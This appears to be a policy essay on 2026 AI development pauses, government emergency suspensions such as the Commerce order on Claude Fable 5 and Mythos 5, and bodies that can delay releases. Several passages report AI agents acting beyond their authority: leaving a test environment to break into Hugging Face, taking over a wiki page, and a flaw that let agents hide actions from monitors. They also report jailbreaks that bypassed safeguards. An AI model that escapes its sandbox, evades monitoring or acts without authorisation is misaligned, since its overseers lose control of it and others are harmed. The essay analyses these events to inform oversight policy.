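The conditions for the autumn halts are much looser. Anthropic is to resume general release when it has improved its misuse classifiers, and pretraining when it is satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Mynavi News reports that the company will delay pretraining further if the improvements are insufficient in January. A better condition for the classifiers would specify a set of attacks, the share of those attacks the classifiers must catch, and the share of harmless requests they may block. Anthropic could keep the attacks secret and still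 publish the two percentages before running the test.

### What outsiders could verify

People outside a company can easily see that a product isn't on the market, but not whether it would have been ready, and they usually can't see training at all. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't disclose this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public didn't know whether the pause was still in force.

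METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, conducted a pilot review inside OpenAI. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The reviewers published their findings three weeks after training resumed. An outside check would have been more useful as a condition for restarting.

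Outsiders also depend on companies to disclose the incidents that might justify a halt. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. These notifications suggest that the company searched seriously, but also that much of the activity had escaped public notice.

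Anthropic has let METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture place evaluators inside the company, according to Johnson. The evaluators could in principle confirm the pretraining delay from the original schedule and the records of large computing jobs. Unless they publish their findings, the public has only the dates Anthropic has given.

### Is Anthropic's delay a real sacrifice?

Tech Trenches doubts that the pretraining delay deserves much credit. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. On 26 October, the company's stock-market prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, five weeks before Amodei presented it as an example of responsible conduct. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime.

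The prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real. A false statement in it could expose Anthropic to legal action, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something. Its early date shows that Anthropic didn't invent the delay for the essay, but not whether November was ever a realistic target.

A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks on their later training anyway, which would make the "pause" an ordinary part of its cycle. Others reply that employees would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would risk its reputation for very little. These replies are reasonable guesses about incentives, but an evaluator with access to Anthropic's training schedule could settle the question.

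The share price is also weak evidence of how much investors expected the delay to hurt Anthropic. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News, which makes it hard to argue that investors expected a heavy loss. But MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy it. Investors had also had five weeks to read about the delay in the prospectus.

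#### Six weeks or three days

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" given how close the leading American companies are to one another. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. He also acknowledges in a footnote to his essay that smaller-scale work continues and will recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

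Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a much smaller figure. His group, the AI Futures Project, models how AI speeds up AI research, and it estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He expects the 14-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it up throughout that period.

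The estimate is so low because researchers go on improving their methods while the large run waits. When the run finally starts, it can use six weeks of new ideas. If a share r of progress continues during a delay of d days, the remaining delay is roughly

d(1 − r)

A delay of two to three days means that continued work recovers about 93 to 95% of the 42 days lost. If research recovered only half, the delay would be 21 days. This calculation simplifies Lifland's model, but it shows that the two sides would have to disagree about how much of the lost time continued work recovers.

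Amodei and Lifland may also both be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic could lose several weeks of sales from its next model even if the halt delayed dangerous capabilities worldwide by only a few days. In that case, the halt's value would depend mostly on what Anthropic did with the six weeks.

The company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and is moving more than 100 others. Moving capabilities researchers may slow the next model more than postponing the run does, because their work would otherwise make up for the delay. It would also be harder to fake, because so many employees would know. Diario TI reports that the company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, though the number is hard to judge without knowing how serious the problems were.

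OpenAI's reinforcement learning pauses in the summer and September add up to 25 days within about ten weeks, although smaller training runs and product work continued during the August halt. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the Hugging Face break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million in computing. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. If OpenAI added no hardware, a 60-day job that consisted entirely of running monitored models would now take 72 days, so permanent safeguards can delay work as much as a short halt.

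#### The cost of withholding a finished model

The open-ended pause on general release may cost Anthropic more revenue than the pretraining delay, because it keeps finished models from customers. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. Tech Trenches uses that earlier delay to play down the six weeks, but it is also evidence against the claim that Anthropic only accepts delays that don't hurt it. thezvi considers the company's record mixed, saying it has sometimes made sacrifices for safety and sometimes failed to.

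Rivals can use the time during a halt to advance their own models. According to Freedom Bunker, Google says the latest of its autumn Gemini 4 releases ranks first on an index of coding agents. One of StanislavKrym's commenters points out that Anthropic loses less if OpenAI has to slow down too. Neither company could have relied on the other slowing down when it decided to stop.

Chinese companies may gain less from a delayed American release than people expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. One way they follow it is *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers. They can't distill a model they can't use, so delaying its release also delays them. This applies less to stolen weights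 or ideas that researchers share in conversation, since neither depends on a public release.

It also works less well for a delay in pretraining, because Chinese companies can keep learning from the models already on the market while Anthropic delays its next one. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on the companies' computing or methods to reduce the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. Anthropic accepted that risk to better protect its weights. If the improvements prevent a single theft, they could preserve more of the lead than Anthropic gave up by delaying six weeks.

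## Emergency suspension by governments

OpenAI and Anthropic called voluntary halts in 2026, but on 12 June the American government imposed one on Anthropic. The government restricted two Claude models that had been available for three days, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide within hours.

A reviewer can test an unreleased model for weeks while the public keeps using the old one. Once a dangerous model is in use, it may harm people each day that testing continues, so officials often order a suspension before they finish gathering evidence. If the suspension turns out to be unwarranted, people will have lost a tool they had begun to rely on.

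Because a government issues an emergency suspension order before it has proof, the order's terms matter a great deal. The order needs a legal basis and enough evidence to satisfy that law. Its terms set which models, functions and users it covers, and whether it expires on a set date or lasts until somebody lifts it. The company may get a hearing before the order, soon afterwards or never. The order also needs to include something the company can do to have it lifted.

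### The order of 12 June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. In response, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

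The warning reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

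The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. It required an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The letter set no end date. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5* reports that the requirement would last until Commerce revised or withdrew it in another letter. In the meantime, Anthropic could apply for licences through the government's export website, but that procedure was of little use for Fable because it suits shipments of physical goods better than a public chatbot.

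Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. He dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organisations at around 100. Although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable, the government presumably allowed it back first because it could vet 100 organisations but not the public.

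Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day and kept Mythos 5 restricted to approved organisations.

### What the public could check

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that Commerce did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis when it acted. The letter became public four days later because Bloomberg obtained it. Most of the available technical evidence therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was harmless.

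Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic therefore concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

These tests are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were easy, but weaker evidence that the bypass worked only on easy tasks. Testing that would require trying the same prompts on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the prompts and results, and Amazon said it does not share details of such discussions with governments.

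The government's assessment is also hard to reconstruct. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Yet Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, since strong safeguards may still have one serious gap, but even a one-page public summary would have helped to explain them.

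The comparison with other models matters because it largely determines whether a suspension does any good. Suppose that the jailbreak is serious with probability q, that it would then cause harm h a day, and that attackers could cause a share s of this harm with other available models. If the suspension costs users c a day, it is worthwhile while

qh(1 − s) > c

If q = 0.5 and h = 100c, a suspension prevents 50 times as much harm as it causes when no other model can do the same damage. If attackers can do 95% of the damage with other models (s = 0.95), the ratio falls to 2.5, and at 99% the suspension causes twice as much harm as it prevents. Officials can get a first estimate of s within a day or two by running the same requests on other models. Thin evidence can therefore justify a suspension of a few days, but an 18-day suspension needs more evidence.

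### What ended the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, as quoted by the Financial Times, gave the broader reason that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models". News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) adds that the export bureau had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by both models, but the quoted phrase includes no measurement.

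Neither side announced a passing score beforehand, so it is unclear whether 95% would have been enough or whether the classifier alone would have ended the order. The figure also applies only to the technique Amazon reported. If someone finds another bypass, Anthropic can't tell from the June decision whether Commerce will suspend Fable again.

When Anthropic announced the return, it promised to give government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to have its technical staff work alongside government evaluators. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to provide computing power for government research. Much of this goes well beyond fixing the fault Amazon found. Anthropic presents the promises as its own proposals and a continuation of earlier work, and nothing public shows that officials demanded them. Still, a company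 has a strong reason to offer more than a repair when an order has no fixed condition for ending.

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Earlier that month, President Trump's executive order had ruled out using its voluntary review to create a mandatory approval. The export order nevertheless worked much like a mandatory approval for at least one model.

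### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which it can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. The department doesn't have to consult the public first, and Kessler said it also doesn't need the State, Defense and Energy departments to sign off, as it does for licence decisions. It had mostly used such letters to stop exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

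The letter cited two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including China and Russia. However, the order covered foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

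Both provisions apply to exports. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the government's argument that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology. But a Fable user receives only text, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if that person actually receives it. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The rule on foreigners inside the country also exempts *object code*, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can reconstruct the readable version from it with effort.

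The government could reply that access amounts to a transfer because foreign companies can use it for distillation. Or it could treat individual answers as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon, a theory that Rozenshtein considers arguable. The second reply would support a ban on certain answers better than a ban on all foreign use. In January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law was enough. Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, so a court had little time to rule while they were in force.

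R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Fable had a chokepoint, because every request had to reach a server that Anthropic or one of its cloud partners could shut off. The problem was that Anthropic could not cut off only foreigners.

The order also covered foreign researchers at Anthropic, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. A short hearing before the order took effect might have prevented this predictable mistake.

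### Approval customer by customer

On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, had asked for a staggered release, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

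This was a request before release, not an emergency suspension. It probably disrupted users much less than the Fable order, because nobody had built anything on GPT-5.6 yet and everyone could keep using its predecessor. OpenAI also used the preview to check whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work.

Officials wanted early access to identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before wide release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. But it is unclear which result would have led them not to intervene in GPT-5.6's release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version did not reach the company's Critical level for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and building blocks for an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself.

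OpenAI could in principle have refused, but Commerce had suspended Anthropic's models only two weeks earlier. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. A company that expects an export order if it refuses is unlikely to see that process as voluntary.

Altman accepted extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers". OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners, and said it should not become the long-term default. Approving customers by name can work for 100 infrastructure companies but not for a million independent developers, and it favours large organisations that officials already know.

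The lack of a public standard also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. Earlier in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he celebrated the June order in a public post. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. These facts don't prove that officials punished Anthropic for the earlier quarrel, but with a published standard, officials could have shown that any company with the same fault would get the same order.

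At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

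A better argument for case-by-case orders is that a rule takes months to write, and the next dangerous ability may be one that nobody anticipated. A private letter can also avoid publicising a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. These are reasons to let officials act quickly and, at first, in confidence, but not to keep the reasons for an order secret after the fix or to leave the order without an end date.

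### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU created such a power in advance, in Article 93 of its AI Act. The European Commission can request that the developer of a general-purpose model meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a large-scale danger to the Union. Withdrawal is more drastic, but the article requires only that a request for it be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably still want an evaluation to support a withdrawal, since the developer could challenge it in court.

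The procedure gives the developer better protection. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a formal dialogue, and the Commission can end the matter by making the developer's promises binding. The Act also applies a rule from European product law that normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure. In urgent cases the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Article 93 sets no maximum length for a withdrawal.

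The Commission has been able to enforce these rules against model developers only since 2 August 2026, so it could not have used them when the Fable dispute began. It does not appear to have withdrawn a model since gaining that power.

### Italy's order on ChatGPT

Italy used privacy law to suspend a chatbot three years before the Fable case. On 30 March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority cited a leak of users' conversations and payment details, and the lack of a proper age check. It also considered that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. OpenAI, which had 20 days to respond, blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

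In April, the authority published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask new users for their age. It had longer to introduce a full age-verification system. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the block.

This order also came before a full investigation, and it lasted longer than the American one. But the authority published its reasons on the first day and the conditions for lifting the order within two weeks, and anyone with a web browser could check several of those conditions. They were easy to state because they concerned notices, forms and legal rights, not the model's capabilities. The same law would be of little use against a model that is good at hacking but handles personal data properly.

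### A shutdown power in the American bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on 23 July by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give the US government a standing power to suspend the most powerful AI systems. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down these systems. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability.

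TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that an order could follow a loss of control over a model, or unintended conduct by a model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for having no shutdown mechanism and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model above a certain level of training compute. At the maximum fine, a company at that threshold would owe a full year of that revenue after defying an order for 25 days.

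In August 2026, after further break-ins by AI agents, Rep. Ted Lieu said he wanted Congress to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

| Power | Ground | Time limit | Chance to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| American export order, June 2026 | Risk of military-intelligence use; emerging technology | None | Disputed calls on the same day |
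| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | None | Normally ten working days beforehand; afterwards if urgent |
| Italian order, 2023 | Breaches of privacy law | None at first; conditions later due mostly by 30 April | 20 days, after the order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | None in Roll Call's account | None in Roll Call's account |

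### Grounds that officials can measure

Only the American bill sets numerical grounds for suspension. Fable would not have met them because it had caused no known death or damage. The bill therefore protects companies from suspension over a disputed jailbreak, but it also prevents officials from acting on a convincing warning until people have died or losses have accumulated.

Even deaths and damage can take a long time to attribute. Anthropic's records held evidence of one break-in for at least six months before anyone noticed it, and a hospital whose systems fail may not know that an AI agent caused the failure. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), the bill would require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records. These requirements should shorten the delay. The word "unintended" may also cause problems. If a criminal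 uses a model to shut down a power grid, the user intended the result but the developer did not.

Loss of control is the more useful ground because it can apply before anyone is hurt. But it needs a definition, and the bill leaves much of the detail to CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. The break-in at Hugging Face might count, since OpenAI's agents had left their test environment, but a definition that covered only released models would exclude it.

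The Fable dispute led to a possible measure for jailbreaks, a severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, because it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

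The result would depend on how the scale combines the scores. An average would put Amazon's technique somewhere in the middle. If a jailbreak first had to give attackers a substantial new ability, the same technique would score very low. The second rule seems better for suspensions, because an easy jailbreak does little harm if attackers gain only what they could get freely from other models. Anthropic argues that recalling models over any narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases, since every company's safeguards have such gaps. However, the companies drafting the scale would benefit from a lenient one, so a government using it should set its own thresholds.

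A second, weaker ground for suspension could be a credible report of a serious jailbreak. This might allow officials to restrict the affected function for 72 hours, long enough to repeat the attack and try it on other models. They could extend the order only if the result met a published threshold. In June, Commerce could have done both tests well before the end of the first week.

### When a model disappears overnight

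Fable's users got no warning. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order forced Anthropic to pull it* describes how the programmer Simon Willison watched his requests succeed and then fail with an error message. Vercel, which passes requests on to many models, told customers it did not know "if or when" Fable would return. The order also cut off Project Glasswing partners from Mythos 5, which they were using to secure critical systems.

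The disruption could have been much worse. Few businesses can have come to depend on Fable after three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A model that companies have used for a year is harder to replace, because they have built their instructions, software and checks around its behavior. Even if a similar model is available immediately, a careful company has to repeat its tests before trusting the replacement with customers' money or medical records.

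Italy's ban on ChatGPT is the closest thing to an experiment on sudden withdrawal. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while searches for ways around the ban rose. In a later version with a larger sample, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. The lasting damage was probably small in 2023, but programmers now rely on AI for far more of their work.

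A narrower order would cause less disruption. The Kill Switch bill would let officials slow a system down instead of shutting it off, and an order could also block only one function, such as searching code for security flaws. Limiting an order to certain people is harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to determine users' nationality. Such controls might have kept Fable running for Americans in June, but only if millions of people had first given Anthropic proof of citizenship.

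## Who may extend a review, and on what grounds

An extension does less damage than an emergency suspension because nobody relies on the model yet, but it is easier to abuse because a request for two more weeks of testing sounds reasonable whatever the motive. An official who dislikes a company could use extensions to keep its products off the market, and a company that controls its own reviewers can make sure they never ask for one.

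A good safety body would be independent of both the company and politicians, know enough about the model to judge it, and have the power to order a delay without the company's consent. Most existing and proposed bodies lack at least one of these qualities.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said the committee could delay a release "along with the full board", which left unclear whether the committee could act alone.

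The committee gained firmer powers a year later, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not opposing the change. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power would cover a case like the flattering GPT-4o update, which passed every test OpenAI had.

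When directors decide on safety, the agreement requires them to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. But it lets the nonprofit change the committee's authority without the Attorney General's consent, as long as it notifies him first. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, says OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security".

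The committee has used its power to delay releases. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that, in November 2025, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He reported no pushback. This is good evidence that the committee has real influence. However, the public learned about the delays only because of the lawsuit, and still doesn't know which models they affected or how long they lasted.

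The committee's independence is less certain. Kolter may not sit on the for-profit company's board, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave the nonprofit a year to have at least one other director who is not on that board. OpenAI met this condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page, notes that the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. A director on both boards may have to delay a product and also account for the lost revenue.

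Kolter can attend all of the company's board meetings and sees the board's papers. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. It therefore depends on company employees to tell it about problems. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether employees told the committee about the warning signs before the break-in at Hugging Face.

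### Other boards and agencies

Other companies have promised board committees too. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so each committee has only the powers its company chooses to give it. It is also hard for directors to delay a profitable model if they can lose their seats for doing so.

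Outside evaluators could give such a committee better information. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its safety work from inside the company. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this plausibly satisfies the accord but falls short of Sam Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal chat.

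OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. None of this lets an assessor delay a model. A simple improvement would be to let the assessors report directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release but apparently has no staff.

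Senator Mark Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board, independent of the companies, with 45 days' access to a model. Opponents blocked the bill on 29 September 2026. Access allows a board to find a fault and warn people about it. To delay a release, the board also needs the legal power to refuse the release or extend the review, and a rule that the model is held back by default if the review isn't finished by day 45.

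Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would let the government block or reverse the release of an AI model if it found the risks unacceptable. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares this to the regulation of aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those four risks, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

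Limiting the power to four risks would make it harder for an official to block a model because he dislikes its political answers. It would also prevent the government from blocking a model that encourages users' delusions or impulsive decisions, since those harms aren't on the list. An agency with a longer list could prevent more kinds of harm but would have more excuses to interfere.

According to Johnson, Amodei suggested in November that new legislation could let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. Johnson calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a newer name for CAISI. The centre would need far more money. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considers too little for systematic testing, and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. An underfunded agency with the power to extend reviews may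 do so simply because it has fallen behind.

Congress could also rely on private auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, the government would license companies to check developers' safety work. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton worries that auditors paid by developers may approve everything, and that a politician would still make the final decision. He also objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released.

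*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without her Republican co-author. Her party, the Democrats, won both houses of Congress in November. The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

| Body | Independence | Information | Power to delay a release alone |
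|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's committee | Most nonprofit directors also sit on the company's board | Company briefings; the chair sees board papers | Yes, under the California agreement |
| Committees under the accord | Members come from the company's own board | Whatever the company provides | Only if the company grants it |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Separate organisations, admitted by OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | No |
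| Auditors under the FRONTIER Act | Licensed by the government, paid by developers | Audits of safety claims and procedures | No, the Commerce Secretary decides |
| Government under Anthropic's June proposal | Independent of companies, exposed to politics | Mandatory third-party tests | Yes, for four risks |

OpenAI's committee has the strongest existing power, but a government agency would be the most independent of the company. A law could let either one start a short extension. The company's committee would probably hear of a problem sooner, and the agency could act if the committee didn't.

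### Two clocks from other industries

Merger control shows how to extend a review when evidence is missing. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust authorities and normally wait 30 days. Before that period ends, the reviewing authority can send a *second request* for documents and data. The companies then can't complete the merger until 30 days after both have substantially complied. To block the merger permanently, the authority must go to court. If it does nothing, the companies may merge when the waiting period ends.

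After a second request, a company that answers slowly delays its own merger. Under the American AI order, a developer that takes 20 days to hand over its test records uses up two-thirds of the government's 30 days. If the order allowed second requests, those 20 days would lengthen the review instead. The authority can normally make only one such request per merger, so it can't keep restarting the review period.

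But the authority can ask for so many documents that companies often need months to produce them. Many companies also agree to wait longer than the law requires, hoping to avoid a lawsuit, so the actual length of a review depends on negotiation. A reviewer of AI models could cause similar delays by asking for everything. Anthropic's hundreds of millions of transcripts would overwhelm the reviewer, but a narrower request for every test run in which a model reached the internet could have exposed the January break-in before release.

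The FDA may extend its target date for a drug review by three months if the drug company submits a *major amendment*, such as a large new safety study. It normally does so only once in each round of review. The company therefore can't overwhelm reviewers with new data just before the deadline, and it knows roughly how long the delay will last.

If AI reviews had a rule like the FDA's, testers would get more time when a developer submitted a substantially new checkpoint. Developers would then have a reason to finish the model before the review starts. They might also put off a useful repair to avoid the delay, so the rule should allow a shorter extension for a small change that affects only a few tests.

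The FDA's extension is less helpful when reviewers develop doubts about evidence they already have. The agency can then refuse the application, because no drug may be sold without approval. A reviewer of AI models who couldn't refuse a release would need the power to extend the review based on its own findings. Extending a deadline also doesn't remove the pressure it creates, so the rush of decisions that researchers found just before FDA deadlines would probably recur at the end of each extension.

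### When any employee can stop the work

Boards meet too rarely to respond quickly when an engineer notices a fault. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that any member of the technical staff, regardless of seniority, be able to halt a training run immediately. Her proposal is for a hypothetical government project to build AI as capable as people, but a private company could adopt most of it.

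The employee would contact one designated person, who would carry out the halt. That person would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the employee would give the compliance and risk teams a written justification. If the teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume.

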